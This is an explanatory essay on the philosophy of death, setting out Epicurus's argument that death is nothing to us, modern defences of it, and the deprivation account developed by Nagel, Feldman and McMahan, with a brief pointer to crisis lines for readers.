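# Whether death is bad for the one who dies, and whether not existing could be better than living

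## What is being asked, and the distinctions the arguments need

The philosophy of death is largely concerned with whether death is bad for the one who dies. Most people assume that it usually is, but the Greek philosopher Epicurus (341–270 BC) denied this and concluded that death is nothing to us. Whether not existing could be preferable to a life like ours is a separate question. Arthur Schopenhauer, writing in nineteenth-century Germany, claimed that not existing would be preferable.

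The two questions are connected by a claim that the American philosopher Thomas Nagel made in *Death* (1970), at the start of the modern debate. If death is an evil, he argued, it is one only because of what it takes away. Anyone who agrees therefore needs a view about the value of life. Epicurus's conclusion that being dead is neither good nor bad for anyone would break this connection, because being dead would then be neither a loss to the happy nor a gain to the unhappy. Pessimists have to explain how their low opinion of life bears on death, and neither Schopenhauer nor the contemporary pessimist David Benatar concludes that people should end their lives.

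A reader who is asking this about their own life now should talk to someone, and most countries have crisis lines for exactly that.

### Dying and being dead

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) describes a living thing as one whose parts can work together to renew and replace themselves, and dying as the loss of that capacity. A frozen embryo has stopped all such activity but can start again, so it is not dead. The word "death" can mean the process of dying, if the loss is gradual, the moment when the loss is complete, or the condition of being dead that follows.

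Dying can hurt, and nobody in this debate denies that pain is bad for the person in pain. In *How Does Death Harm the Deceased?*, Cyr therefore sets dying aside and asks about death, the condition that follows, where harm is much harder to explain. Nagel says he would not really object to dying if death did not follow.

Nagel also doubts that people object to being dead as such. The good of being alive accumulates, so Bach had more of it than Schubert because he lived longer. If being dead were bad in the same way, Shakespeare would by now have suffered about three centuries more of it than Proust, which seems absurd. Nagel thinks people mind losing life. This makes it difficult to say when the misfortune occurs, a problem philosophers have written about extensively.

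A smaller puzzle is how someone who no longer exists can be in any condition at all, including being dead. The philosopher Jay Rosenberg proposed a deflationary answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts. On this view, "Socrates is dead" means roughly that Socrates died before now, which can be true even if Socrates no longer exists.

### The assumption that death is the end

Nagel uses "death" to mean permanent death, with no conscious survival of any kind. In *Posthumous Harm*, Heathwood (2025) makes the stronger assumption that a person stops existing at the moment of death. This is the termination assumption, and the arguments in this area generally rely on it.

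Philosophers assume that death ends a person's existence because an afterlife would make the puzzle disappear, not because they have all rejected one. If people went on having experiences after death, later events could please or hurt them in the ordinary way. The hard case is when nobody is left to be pleased or hurt. Cyr suggests that believers treat the assumption as a hypothesis and ask what they would think about the harm of death if they did not expect to survive it. Nagel thinks the answer matters to believers anyway, since how we view immortality depends partly on how we view death.

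Some philosophers, including Fred Feldman, think that a person continues to exist for a time as a corpse. Whether they are right matters less here than it might seem, because corpses have no experiences and eventually decay, and some deaths leave no corpse.

The assumption does not settle what a person is, or therefore exactly when a person ends. If people are human animals, they end when the animal does. If they are minds, someone whose body survives without a working mind is already gone. If survival requires keeping certain psychological features, very severe dementia might end a person while some sort of mind remains. But the biological boundary does not seem to be the important one for questions of value. Nagel observes that almost everyone would be indifferent between dying at once and falling at once into a coma that ended in death twenty years later, because organic survival alone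 adds nothing to what they care about.

### Never existing, ceasing, and living a shorter time

"Would it be better not to exist?" can mean three different things. The question may compare existing with never having existed, continuing to live with ceasing to exist now, or a longer life with a shorter one, each taken as a whole. An argument that succeeds for one of these comparisons can fail for another.

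Brown (2023), in *Better than nothing*, gives the example of someone who wanted ketchup on their chips, gets vinegar, and says it is better than nothing. "Nothing" here means the chips without a topping. In general, to call X better than nothing is to say that Y with X added is better than Y alone. If X is the last part of a life, Y is the part already lived, but if X is a whole life, there is no Y, because there is no earlier part to add it to.

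Brown thinks that comparisons with never existing are not meaningful. To say that one world is better for a woman than another is to compare how her life goes in each, and she has no life in a world where she never exists. He does not insist on this, and the question is still debated. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) ask in *The Value of Existence* whether it can be better or worse for a person to exist than not to exist. Brown's example of Annabelle shows why the issue needs separate treatment. Annabelle has a wretched life, which her parents could have foreseen. One can hold that her life is bad and still deny that coming into existence harmed her, because she would not have had a better life otherwise. Nagel makes a similar point about good lives. Beethoven's childlessness may have been sad for Beethoven, but it was no misfortune for the children he never had.

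That difficulty about the missing person is much smaller when we compare ceasing to exist with continuing to live, because there is already someone with a past, attachments and plans, and the comparison concerns what would follow from here. Metz (2021) notes in *Life Worth Living* that the everyday phrase "a life worth living" can mean either a life worth starting or a life worth continuing.

Comparing a shorter life with a longer one sounds like the same exercise, and on a simple view of value it is. Suppose the value of a life is the sum of the value of its periods. Then

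*value of the longer life − value of the shorter life = value of the added years,*

and it makes no difference whether one looks at the coming years or at the two lives entire. Not everyone accepts the sum. Some philosophers think that a life which starts badly and improves is better than one that starts well and declines, even if both contain the same total. If the pattern counts too, a pleasant but uneventful final decade could be good year by year and still do little for the life as a whole, or could do a great deal for it by bringing an old difficulty to a happy end.

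Never existing is also not the same as having a very short life. Brown's formal method is to imagine a life "truncated" at an earlier time, meaning one that matches the original up to that point and then ends. In his framework, a truncated life may last only a nanosecond, but it must last for some time, so shortening a life this way cannot produce a case in which the person never exists.

### What makes things good or bad for a person

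Something is intrinsically bad for a person if it is bad in itself, and extrinsically bad if it is bad because of what it causes or prevents. The pain of a dentist's drill is intrinsically bad, but the filling may be extrinsically good because it spares the patient months of toothache. A sedative that makes someone sleep through a celebration can be extrinsically bad for them without causing any discomfort, because they miss something they would have enjoyed. People who think that being dead is bad usually mean that it is extrinsically bad.

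The dentist example also shows why we need a notion of lifetime well-being, which is how good a whole life is for the one who lives it. The appointment improves the patient's life overall even though it makes the afternoon worse. The Stanford entry on death applies the idea to a woman called Hilda, who dies painlessly at 25. Had she lived, she would have prospered for 25 years and then suffered for five. Those thirty years would have made her life much better overall, despite the bad ending, and in that sense her death is bad for her. The example stipulates how her remaining years would have gone, which nobody knows about an actual person.

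The comparison requires a theory of what makes a life go well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts such theories into the three standard groups, which differ on cases like the following. Suppose Hilda spent her twenties writing a novel and loved the work, but never found out that the friends who praised her drafts laughed at them in private.

- **Hedonism** counts only pleasant experience as good in itself and only painful experience as bad in itself. Hilda's happy evenings at her desk made her life better. The mockery did her no harm, since she never felt it.
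- **Desire theories** count getting what one wants. Hilda wanted her friends' honest respect and did not have it, so her life went worse than she knew.
- **Objective list theories** hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people in their own right. Hilda lacked real friendship and was wrong about something important to her, and both facts count against her life however content she was.

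Many readers will side against the hedonist here. The philosopher Robert Nozick supported their intuition by imagining a machine that could give a person any experience they liked, including the experience of writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank. He thought it would be a mistake to plug in. Hedonists can reply that people get more pleasure in the long run if they care about things other than pleasure, so distrust of the machine is a useful habit but poor evidence about value. The rival theories also have problems, and there is no consensus on which theory is right. Aristotle remarked that we desire things because we think them good, which suggests that desire theories have the explanation backwards. Critics of objective lists object to telling people that something benefits them when they neither want nor enjoy it.

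Heathwood points out that desire theories and list theories can both allow that events after a person's death are bad for that person, while hedonism cannot. A hedonist can still think that death itself is bad for someone, because their life might have contained more pleasure if they had not died when they did.

Even with a theory of well-being, we still have to decide how to weigh the good in a life against the bad. Brown considers a life with 12 units of pleasure and 8 of pain (the units are imaginary, since nobody can measure either this way). If pleasure and pain weigh the same, the life comes to 12 − 8 = 4, and is good. But some hedonists think that pain is worse than pleasure is good. If pain counts double, the same life comes to 12 − 16 = −4, and is bad. Two people could therefore agree about every pleasure and pain in a life and still disagree about whether it was good. Any general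 verdict on human life, optimistic or pessimistic, relies on some such weighting, so it is fair to ask pessimists where their weights come from.

Nagel thinks that adding up the good and bad contents of a life leaves out the value of being alive and having experiences at all. If we set aside everything that makes experience better or worse, he writes, what remains is "emphatically positive", so a life can be worth living even when its bad contents outweigh its good ones. *The Neutrality of Life* defends the opposing view that life itself contributes nothing, and that all the value or disvalue lies in what a particular life is like. The disagreement matters because, if Nagel is right, every conscious life is better by some amount than its contents alone would make it.

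### Bad for others, wrong to cause, fit to be feared

These questions concern what is bad *for the one who dies*. A death is also bad for other people, often terribly so. Cyr and Nagel both leave that aside because grief is not philosophically puzzling in the way that harm to the dead is. Their choice of topic implies nothing about how much grief matters.

Whether an act is wrong is also a separate question from whether it harms someone. An illness can be very bad for someone without anybody having done wrong, and an act can wrong a person without making their life go worse. Heathwood imagines a man, Zed, who has asked to be cremated but whose survivors bury him instead. They seem to wrong him, perhaps by harming him, but perhaps by breaking a promise or violating his rights, neither of which requires harm. So someone persuaded by Epicurus that being dead harms nobody need not conclude that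 killing is permissible.

Nagel rejects the common explanation that people fear death because they try to imagine being dead, fail, and find the failure frightening. Being completely unconscious is equally impossible to imagine from the inside, yet people who dread death do not usually dread dreamless sleep. But even if death is bad for the reason Nagel gives, it does not follow that fear is the fitting response. Someone who will miss a celebration has reason for regret but hardly for terror, and the same might be true of a deprivation that nobody will feel. A painful illness is a more natural object of fear, and an Epicurean can agree, since Epicurus counted only pain as bad in itself.

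## Epicurus's argument that death is nothing to us

Epicurus held that people live well once they are free from bodily pain and fear, and he thought the fear of death had no basis. He gave his reasons in a short letter to a follower, Menoeceus. The letter survives in Diogenes Laertius's *Vitae philosophorum* (1925 edition), an ancient collection of philosophers' lives. The same work preserves the Principal Doctrines, forty maxims that a disciple may have extracted from Epicurus's longer writings.

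### What Epicurus wrote

In *Letter to Menoeceus* (sections 124 to 127), Epicurus tells his reader to get used to the belief that death is nothing to us, and gives two reasons. The first is that good and evil require awareness, and death removes all awareness. The second is that a person and that person's death never coincide, because death has not arrived while the person exists, and "when death is come, we are not". He concludes that death does not concern the living, to whom it has not yet happened, or the dead, who no longer exist.

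Principal Doctrine 2 gives a shorter, more physical version of the argument. After death the body breaks up into its elements and has no feeling, and what has no feeling is nothing to us.

Translations of the letter differ on how good and evil relate to sensation. In Robert Drew Hicks's version, good and evil "imply" sentience, while in the version that Cyr quotes, they "lie in" sensation. If good and evil lie in sensation, then only experiences are good or bad in themselves, which is hedonism or something close to it. If they merely imply sentience, there must be someone sentient for anything to be good or bad, but the good and bad things need not be experiences. Modern defenders of Epicurus have built arguments on both ideas.

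Some philosophers have doubted that Epicurus meant the argument seriously. Mary Mothersill thought it might be little more than a debater's flourish. Rosenbaum (1986), in *How to Be Dead and Not Care*, replies that Epicurus sought peace of mind by finding out the truth, and expected the truth to conflict with common sense. If so, the common belief that death is bad is no objection to him. But Rosenbaum admits that the argument as Epicurus expressed it doesn't amount to much.

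### The argument in numbered steps

Interpreters have therefore had to fill in the argument's missing steps. The following version is close to the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and uses "death" throughout to mean being dead.

1. Only experiences are good or bad in themselves for a person.
2. Being dead is not an experience.
3. So being dead is not intrinsically good or bad for the person who has died. (From 1 and 2.)
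4. Something is extrinsically good or bad for a person only if it causes them to have experiences that are good or bad in themselves.
5. Being dead does not cause the person who has died to have any experiences.
6. So being dead is not extrinsically good or bad for that person. (From 4 and 5.)
7. Whatever is good or bad for a person is either intrinsically or extrinsically so.
8. So being dead is neither good nor bad for the person who has died. (From 3, 6 and 7.)

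Epicurus more or less states premises 1 and 2, and premise 5 follows from his remark that we and our deaths never coincide. Interpreters supply premises 4 and 7. Premise 7 looks harmless, but the argument depends heavily on premise 4, which is about causes, and the evidence that Epicurus held it is indirect. Later in the letter he advises passing up pleasures that lead to greater discomfort and putting up with pains that lead to greater pleasure. So he thought things could be good or bad because of what they bring about, and his examples all involve causing pleasure or pain. But he never says that causing pleasure or pain is the only way for something to be extrinsically good or bad.

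The argument needs premise 4. Voorhoeve (2018), in *Epicurus on Pleasure, a Complete Life, and Death*, describes a common charge, which he traces to Fred Feldman, that Epicurus reasons badly. Hedonism and the absence of feeling establish step 3, that being dead is not bad in itself, but Epicurus appears to infer from this that it is not bad at all. A death might still be bad because of the good things it prevents, which is the basis of the deprivation account.

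### Needing an experience and needing a subject

Cyr finds separate arguments in the letter, which people often run together. One relies on an experience requirement: everything bad for a person consists in sensation, and the dead have no sensations. The other relies on an existence requirement, which Cyr takes from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. An event can be good or bad for someone only if, at the time of the event, that person exists and could at least possibly experience it. (Cyr notes that one can also read the remark about never coinciding as a point about *when* death could harm anyone, which raises the timing question.)

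Someone can reject one requirement and keep the other. Suppose a mother wants her daughter to be happy, and the daughter is happy, but so far away that the mother will never hear of it. On a desire theory of well-being, the mother's life goes better for this, although it never affects her experience. A desire theorist therefore has to reject the experience requirement, but can keep the existence requirement and hold that every benefit and harm needs somebody to receive it. If people go on existing for a while as corpses, as Feldman believes, the existence requirement does not rule out harm to them during that time, but the experience requirement does, since corpses feel nothing. Principal Doctrine 2 mentions only the loss of feeling, so it works even on Feldman's view.

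The existence requirement is also unclear. Frugé, in *Epicureanism and Skepticism about Practical Reason*, takes it to mean that a person can suffer harm only while they exist, and argues that on one reading the deprivation account satisfies it, so death can make the deceased worse off. He thinks the most plausible Epicurean view is the stronger claim that no merely possible state of affairs can be good or bad relative to the person who dies. That would rule out any appeal to the years the person would have had. But this claim is hard to accept, because anyone who chooses between two futures is comparing at least one state of affairs that will never be actual.

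### Painful dying, and dread

Rosenbaum applies the argument only to being dead, not to dying. The Stanford entry accepts that dying painfully is bad for the person by Epicurus's own standard. It adds that, for a strict Epicurean, dying is neither good nor bad for someone who sleeps through it.

Epicurus had a separate consolation for pain. According to Principal Doctrine 4, extreme pain is brief, and long illnesses allow more pleasure than pain. This is not true of all illnesses, but his argument about being dead does not depend on it.

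Epicurus also responds to someone who admits that death will not hurt when it comes but says that the prospect of it hurts now. He calls this foolish, because if something causes no distress when it is present, distress at expecting it is groundless. Rosenbaum explains the idea with a visit to the dentist. Someone facing a root canal suffers both the anticipation and the pain, while someone facing death suffers only the anticipation. That anticipation is really bad for them, but nothing bad follows it, and understanding this could rid them of it.

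This gives people a reason to stop worrying only if they already accept the main argument, and it doesn't support that argument. If some things are bad for us without ever hurting, it can be reasonable to dread them. For example, a man might reasonably dread that his wife will come to despise him, even if she would hide it so well that he never suffered from it.

Philosophical Disquisitions' *Is Death Bad or Just Less Good?* (2012), a discussion of Aaron Smuts's defence of Epicurus, separates the claim that death is not bad for the one who dies from the claim that nobody should fear it. The first claim supports the second. Rosenbaum thinks the fear is mistaken. He suggests that it arises because centuries of teaching about an afterlife have left even unbelievers with a vague expectation that something awful may follow death, and because people confuse being dead with dying, which can be terrible.

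### Whether more time would hold more pleasure

A hedonist who enjoys life seems to have an obvious reason to want more of it. Bernard Williams raised this objection to the Epicureans by comparing a life that ends before the person has had any of life's rewards with one that contains them in full and lasts into old age. He argued that if the rewards are worth having, more of them is better than less, so it matters whether a person dies earlier or later.

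Epicurus's answer starts from an unusual view of pleasure. According to Principal Doctrine 3, pleasure reaches its limit once all pain is gone. Principal Doctrine 19 adds that unlimited time holds no greater pleasure than limited time, if we measure the limits of pleasure by reason. According to Principal Doctrine 20, the flesh sets no limit to pleasure and would need infinite time to supply it, but a mind that understands the flesh's goal and limit, and has lost its fears about eternity, achieves a complete life and no longer needs infinite time. Such a mind still does not avoid pleasure, and would gladly live another good day. The Letter to Menoeceus adds that the wise want the most pleasant time and not merely the longest, just as people choose the more pleasant food and not simply the larger portion.

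As it stands, this does not answer Williams. Even if there is a limit on how pleasant any moment can be, a longer life can contain more pleasure. Suppose a day entirely free of pain and fear has the greatest value a day can have, *m*. If the value of a life is the sum of the value of its days, ten such days are worth 10*m* and twenty are worth 20*m*. The food comparison does not help either, because the larger portion may be just as pleasant as the smaller one. To answer Williams, Epicurus has to deny that the value of the days adds up in this way.

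Voorhoeve tries to show how he could. His Epicurean sage has trained her desires so that no important desire depends on her survival. For example, she has already arranged for her friends to be looked after when she is gone. She wants to be tranquil tomorrow *if* she is alive, but she does not want to stay alive in order to be tranquil. Voorhoeve then adds the principle that something is bad for a reasonable and well-informed adult only if it thwarts one of their desires. Since death thwarts none of the sage's desires, more time would not have made her life better, and her life has been complete since she first became tranquil.

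In this defence, unlike in the eight-step argument, Voorhoeve allows that death would be bad for someone if a longer life would have been better for them, and denies only that it would have been better for the sage. He accepts that death can be bad for Epicureans who have not yet reached tranquillity. He quotes the ancient Epicurean Philodemus, who thought it reasonable to try to live long enough to reach it and said that some young people die miserably because they have not. Voorhoeve's argument does not cover people who are not Epicureans.

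An ordinary hedonist also has no reason to accept the added principle about desires. If pleasure is good in itself, an extra pleasant year seems good for someone whether or not they were set on having it. Voorhoeve himself says that the sage gives up a lot for her safety. She can have no projects that require her to stay alive, apart from the pursuit of tranquillity, and nobody she loves can depend on her for much of their happiness. Few parents could meet this last condition, and it is hard to see why they should want to.

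### Why being dead cannot be a benefit either

The argument implies that being dead is neither good nor bad. Rosenbaum concludes only that it is not bad, but replacing "bad" with "good" in his premises yields the conclusion that it is not good either. Epicurus evidently saw this. He writes that people sometimes avoid death as the greatest of evils and at other times choose it as a respite from the evils of life. On his view both attitudes are mistaken, the second because the dead cannot enjoy a respite.

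This can seem odd from a philosopher who identified the greatest pleasure with the absence of pain. A rival school, the Cyrenaics, mocked him for making happiness the condition of a corpse. But Epicurus meant a state that a living person feels, and a corpse feels nothing. Voorhoeve says this state includes a sense of security, the ability to become absorbed in a conversation or a piece of cheese without worrying, and some pride in having reached it by one's own thinking.

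Anyone who thinks a death can be good for the sufferer because it prevents suffering must also accept that a death can be bad for someone because it prevents happiness. So it is inconsistent to use Epicurus's argument to deny that one death is a loss and then claim that another is a benefit.

In the same letter, Epicurus rebukes a man who repeats an old saying, found in the poet Theognis, that it would be good not to be born, and that anyone who has been born should pass through the gates of Hades as quickly as possible. Epicurus asks why the man is still alive if he believes this. If the man is joking, he is foolish, because nobody who hears him believes it. Epicurus is accusing him of insincerity rather than advising him to die. Just before this, Epicurus says that the wise person neither rejects life nor fears its end, and he then speaks of the desirability of life.

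The accusation of insincerity does not apply to all pessimists. The man in the letter claims both that it would be best never to be born and that it is best to die soon. Many pessimists make only the first claim, and they can sincerely think that a life was not worth starting but is worth continuing. People also stay alive for the sake of others, or because of attachments they have formed since birth. Epicurus could have drawn a better reply from his own argument. The man supposes that he would be better off dead, but being dead would not be better for him, because there would be nothing good in it and he would not exist to be better off.

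### Harms that nobody feels

Most objections to the argument attack the claim that everything good or bad consists in experience. Nagel used two cases against that claim in *Death*, and Cyr discusses both.

In the first, a man's friends betray him. In Cyr's version, they spread lies about him to his family and his other friends, but he never finds out or notices anyone treating him differently. Most people think this is bad *for him*, not merely bad behaviour by his friends. If they are right, something can be bad for a person without being a painful experience or causing one, and premises 1 and 4 cannot both be true.

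An Epicurean can deny that the betrayal is bad for the man. Cyr finds this hard to believe, partly because the same denial would apply to other hidden wrongs, such as spying on someone who never learns of it. But the denial is not absurd. Unlike the man, we know what the friends did, and it is hard to imagine the case without also imagining how he would feel if he knew.

In Nagel's other case, a brain injury reduces an intelligent adult to the mental condition of a contented infant. A custodian meets all his remaining wants, and he does not mind his condition. Nagel thinks this is a severe misfortune for the man himself, and that the person we pity is the adult he was, since there is nothing unfortunate about being a contented infant. A strict Epicurean has to disagree. If the injury was painless and the patient is content, it has caused him no bad experiences, so by premise 4 it did him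 no harm. This is harder to accept than the verdict about betrayal, which concerned secrets and reputation, because this man has lost nearly everything he cared about.

The brain injury also bears on the existence requirement, because Nagel says there is some doubt whether the original man still exists. If he does not, and the injury was still a misfortune for him, then a misfortune can befall someone who no longer exists, and death could be another example. Nussbaum replied that we probably feel sure of the man's misfortune partly because there is still someone who is continuous with the earlier adult and very plausibly identical with him. After a death, no such person remains.

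Cyr points out that this reply works against any example about the living, since there is always a living subject. Critics of Epicurus therefore turned to events after death. In one of Nussbaum's later examples, someone burns the *Aeneid* when Virgil dies, as he is said to have asked. The poem then has no influence on later literature, and his life's work looks much less successful. Nussbaum came to think it not implausible that later events alter the significance of such a life. A committed Epicurean will say that none of this makes any difference to Virgil. John Martin Fischer calls this a dialectical stalemate, in which each side's examples convince only those who already agree. That seems right about Virgil but less so about the brain injury, where even people with no settled view about death tend to think that something terrible has happened to the man.

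### How modern Epicureans defend the premises

Rosenbaum responds by weakening the experience requirement. On his version, something is bad for people only if they *can* experience it at some point. The betrayed man could have found out about the betrayal, so his case is not a counterexample. Rosenbaum then argues that people can experience only what begins before they die, and their being dead does not begin before they die, so it is not bad for them.

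Rosenbaum supports the premise with examples of people who lack a sense. A terrible performance of a Mozart symphony is not bad for a deaf man, and the stench of a cheroot is not bad for a woman born unable to smell. He concludes that what someone cannot experience is not bad for them. The examples are convincing, but they are rather special cases. What is bad about a terrible performance is how it sounds, so it does no harm to someone who cannot hear it. People who think the betrayed man is unfortunate do not think that the bad thing about betrayal is how it feels.

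Rosenbaum uses "experience" to mean something broader than conscious feeling. In this sense, a person experiences something only if it causally affects them, but they need not be aware of it, just as people undergo low-level radiation without noticing. This supports his claim that people experience only what begins before they die, since effects come after their causes. The brain injury affects the patient, so Rosenbaum can also accept that it is bad for him. But a broader notion of experience is further from the thought that made Epicurus persuasive, which was that death will not hurt.

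Harry Silverstein rejected the claim that people can experience only what begins before they die. He argued that someone can grieve over a distant friend's death and, if we treat distance in time like distance in space, over their own future death too. Rosenbaum replied that having feelings about an event is not enough to count as experiencing it. British people in the early 1940s dreaded a Nazi invasion, but they did not experience one, because it never took place.

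Fischer objected to the word "can" in Rosenbaum's premise. In his version of the betrayal story, a man called White is ready to prevent the victim from ever finding out. The victim now cannot discover the betrayal, yet it seems no less bad for him than before. An Epicurean might reply that "can" may refer to ability or to opportunity. The victim has the ability to learn the truth and lacks only the opportunity, whereas the deaf man and the dead lack the ability. This reply saves Rosenbaum's premise from the example, but he would still have to explain why an ability matters so much if the person will never get to use it.

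Smuts instead keeps the claim that only experiential states have value in themselves for a person, and concentrates on defending the claim about causes. In his version, the Dead End Argument, an event is extrinsically bad if and only if it leads to something intrinsically bad. Death leads to an experiential blank, which contains nothing bad. Smuts defends the claim about causes mainly by trying to defeat the alternatives. Philosophical Disquisitions considers a positive argument for it, that extrinsic value has to come from intrinsic value and causation is the most plausible way for it to do so, but admits that this may be the same claim in different words.

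He also has a reply to Nozick's experience machine, which many people take to show that experience is not all that matters. Even if it shows that pleasant experiences are worth less when they are illusions, it does not follow that having no experiences is bad for anyone. Philosophical Disquisitions makes this point by saying that experience may be necessary for value even if it is not sufficient. An Epicurean could extend the point to the betrayed man and say that the lies make his happy evenings with those friends worth less than he thinks. That would explain why we feel sorry for him while still making experience part of every harm, so the dead, who have no experiences, could not be harmed. But this reply gives up pure hedonism, and it does not obviously help with the brain injury, since the patient's simple pleasures are genuine.

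James Stacey Taylor's *Death, Posthumous Harm, and Bioethics* (2012) defends what he calls full-blooded Epicureanism, the view that death does not harm the person who dies and that later events can neither harm nor wrong the dead. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the position as hedonistic, and Taylor attributes part of the appeal of posthumous harm to people's rejection of hedonism. Because he does not weaken the Epicurean view, he avoids the awkward halfway positions, but he has to persuade people that their reaction to unfelt harms is mistaken.

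Critics have also asked what would follow in practice if the argument were right. Kaufman argues in *Comments on Death, Posthumous Harm and Bioethics* that, if Taylor is right, killing in war is morally inconsequential, there is no merit in saving people from death, and execution is not a punishment. Taylor replies that we may have other reasons for our practices, and that human beings may be unable to stop thinking that death is bad. Kaufman finds little comfort in the second reply, and compares it to carrying on as a Christian after realising that there is no God. The first reply is better, since killing can be wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with harm to the dead. Saving a life is harder to explain this way, because people who pull a stranger out of a river think they are doing it for the stranger's sake.

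Two recent defences concede more to critics. Rubio, in *Death's Shadow Lightened*, argues that the harm of death is either non-existent or mundane, so death does not call for dread even if it does harm us. Sušnik (2020) distinguishes what is good or bad for a person's *life* from what is good or bad for the *person*, and suggests that one can consistently hold that death is good or bad for the life but neither for the person. He leaves open whether someone who holds this is still an Epicurean. The distinction would let a defender agree that the man in Williams's shorter life had the worse life, and deny only that his death was bad for him. Many people would think that, in calling a death bad, they had only ever meant that it made the person's life worse.

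## The deprivation account

Epicurus's argument depends on the assumption that something can be extrinsically bad for people only if it causes them to have bad experiences. Philosophers who accept the deprivation account reject that assumption. They follow Nagel, who argued in *Death* that things can also be bad because of the good they prevent.

A sedative that makes someone sleep through a celebration is bad for them because it deprives them of enjoyment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with an anaesthetic during surgery, which is good for a patient who would otherwise feel the knife, whether or not it brings her any pleasure afterwards. Both people feel nothing while unconscious, so the two cases differ only in what each person would have felt if awake.

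An Epicurean can point out that the patient wakes up and the dead do not, so it is harder to say when the dead suffer their loss. But the example suggests that Epicurus's assumption about causes is too narrow even for the living. A loss can also be bad for someone who doesn't know what they missed. *The Cost of Dying* (Demirli, 2025) discusses Guy de Maupassant's story *The Necklace*, in which Mathilde Loisel loses a borrowed necklace and spends ten years in hardship to pay for a diamond replacement. She then learns that the original was worthless. If she had never found out, those years would have been just as unnecessary, and her life would have fallen just as far short of the one she could have had.

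### The formula and three futures

Bradley (2007), in *How Bad Is Death?*, says that the deprivation account might be considered the received view of why death is bad. He and Fred Feldman are among its best-known defenders. Feldman's version is a general formula for how good or bad any event is for someone. We take the value of the life the person leads if the event happens, and subtract the value of the life they would lead if it did not. To find out whether moving to Bolivia was bad for a woman called Dolores, for example, we compare her life there with the life she would have had at home. For a death, the formula becomes

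*value of the death = value of the actual life − value of the life the person would have had without that death.*

Feldman imagined dying on a flight to Europe. He supposed that his life would be worth 500 to him, in arbitrary units, if he died on the way, and 1,100 if he arrived safely and lived to enjoy his retirement. The first row of this table uses his numbers, and the other two change what would have followed a safe landing.

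| What would have followed | Actual life | Life without that death | Value of the death |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long and happy retirement | 500 | 1,100 | 500 − 1,100 = −600 |
| Years of severe suffering with little relief | 500 | 350 | 500 − 350 = +150 |
| Two pleasant months, then death from an undetected illness | 500 | 505 | 500 − 505 = −5 |

The formula as stated covers everything the death changes, including any pain in dying. To isolate the loss, we have to suppose the death is painless.

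If the value of a life is the sum of the values of its periods, the past cancels out, and the value of a death is minus the value of the years it prevented. Bradley points out that, on the deprivation account, how bad a death is need not depend on how good the earlier life was. Many people disagree, and find a death less tragic if the person had already lived well or accomplished great things. A deprivationist could accommodate them by denying that the value of a life is a simple sum. But these people may really be judging the life. When someone accomplished a lot, there is more to celebrate at the funeral, but it doesn't follow that dying was less bad for them.

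### Deaths that are good for the one who dies

The second row of the table has a positive result, so the death is good for the traveller, because it prevents more bad than good. Mosakas (2025), in *Life Extension and the Badness of Death*, sees no problem with this consequence, and Jeff McMahan (1988), in *Death and the Value of Life*, counts it in the account's favour. Most people think that death is sometimes no misfortune for a person whose remaining life would not have been worth living, and McMahan connects such cases with the debate about euthanasia. An Epicurean has to say that they are mistaken, since for an Epicurean being dead can't be a benefit either.

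The result depends entirely on the figure of 350, which the example stipulates, and nobody has such a figure for their own future. McMahan notes that Epicurus's argument threatens the common belief that suicide can be irrational. The deprivation account supports that belief, because a person can feel certain that nothing good lies ahead and be wrong, and by dying would lose all the good they had failed to foresee. The formula also leaves out a death's effects on other people and does not settle whether anyone may cause a death.

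Deprivationists disagree about which deaths are good and which are bad. Mosakas, following Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin, distinguishes the typical version of the account from Nagel's. The typical version counts only the particular goods in the lost future. Nagel thinks that experience is valuable in itself, so every death that ends a conscious life takes away something good, even if it also prevents something terrible. Suppose that, in the second row, being conscious for those years would have been worth 200. The future then comes to −150 + 200 = 50, and the death has a value of −50 instead of +150. Mosakas sees little reason to count this extra value, and thinks that a life in which bad experiences outweigh good ones is no better for someone than not existing. Neither version settles how often people's futures would be good, and Schopenhauer disagrees with most of his readers about that.

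### Choosing the life to compare with

The formula requires us to choose one particular alternative life, and this choice is the hardest part of the account. Nagel wrote that a person's future seems open-ended from the inside, so that death, however inevitable, cancels "indefinitely extensive possible goods". McMahan objects that this would make everyone's loss infinite, so we could not explain why dying at thirty is usually worse than dying at eighty. We can also imagine dreadful futures as easily as wonderful ones, so comparing a death with whatever we can imagine does not show that it was bad. He concludes that we should ask what *would* have happened if the person had not died when they did. They would still have died later, and the loss is the life in between.

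But the phrase "if he had not died" is vague. McMahan's first example is Mort, who dies of cancer at thirty. If he had not died, perhaps doctors would have cured him, or he would never have had cancer, and he would have lived a long and prosperous life. Or perhaps he would only have avoided the haemorrhage that killed him, and the cancer would have killed him in some other way after a few more days of agony. His death was a tragedy compared with the long life, but possibly good compared with a few more days of agony. McMahan accepts both comparisons but wants a single verdict that does not depend on context.

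The problem is worse when the victim would soon have died of something else. In McMahan's next case, a bus runs over two men as they step off the kerb. Schmoe has just turned thirty and is in robust health. Joe is twenty-nine and a half, and an autopsy reveals that he had a symptomless disease that would have killed him within two months. Most people who learned this would come to think that Joe lost much less than Schmoe. McMahan supports this revised view by arguing that if a bystander knew about the disease and could save only one of the men, it would be better to save Schmoe, other things being equal, because he had more to lose.

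Joe's mother is unlikely to find this comforting. If the disease had killed Joe two months later, everyone would have called that a tragedy, because without the disease he could have expected a long life. She may wonder how dying sooner can be less bad for him.

In the third case, a young cavalry officer is riding in the charge of the Light Brigade when a soldier named Ivan shoots him dead. If Ivan had missed, another soldier, Boris, would have killed him a few seconds later. The reasoning that seemed right about Joe implies that Ivan's bullet deprived the officer of only a few seconds of life and was hardly a misfortune, which McMahan finds unacceptable.

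Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the standard theory of what would have happened, but it does not solve the problem by itself. Under this theory, we consider the possible situation without the death that is most like the actual one. In the officer's case, that could be one where Ivan's bullet grazes him and Boris then kills him. Rubio adapts another of McMahan's cases, in which a careless driver kills twenty-year-old Phillip a week before an undetected aneurysm would have burst. In the most similar situation, the same car kills him a moment earlier or later. Even if we exclude every accident at that crossing, Phillip gains only a week.

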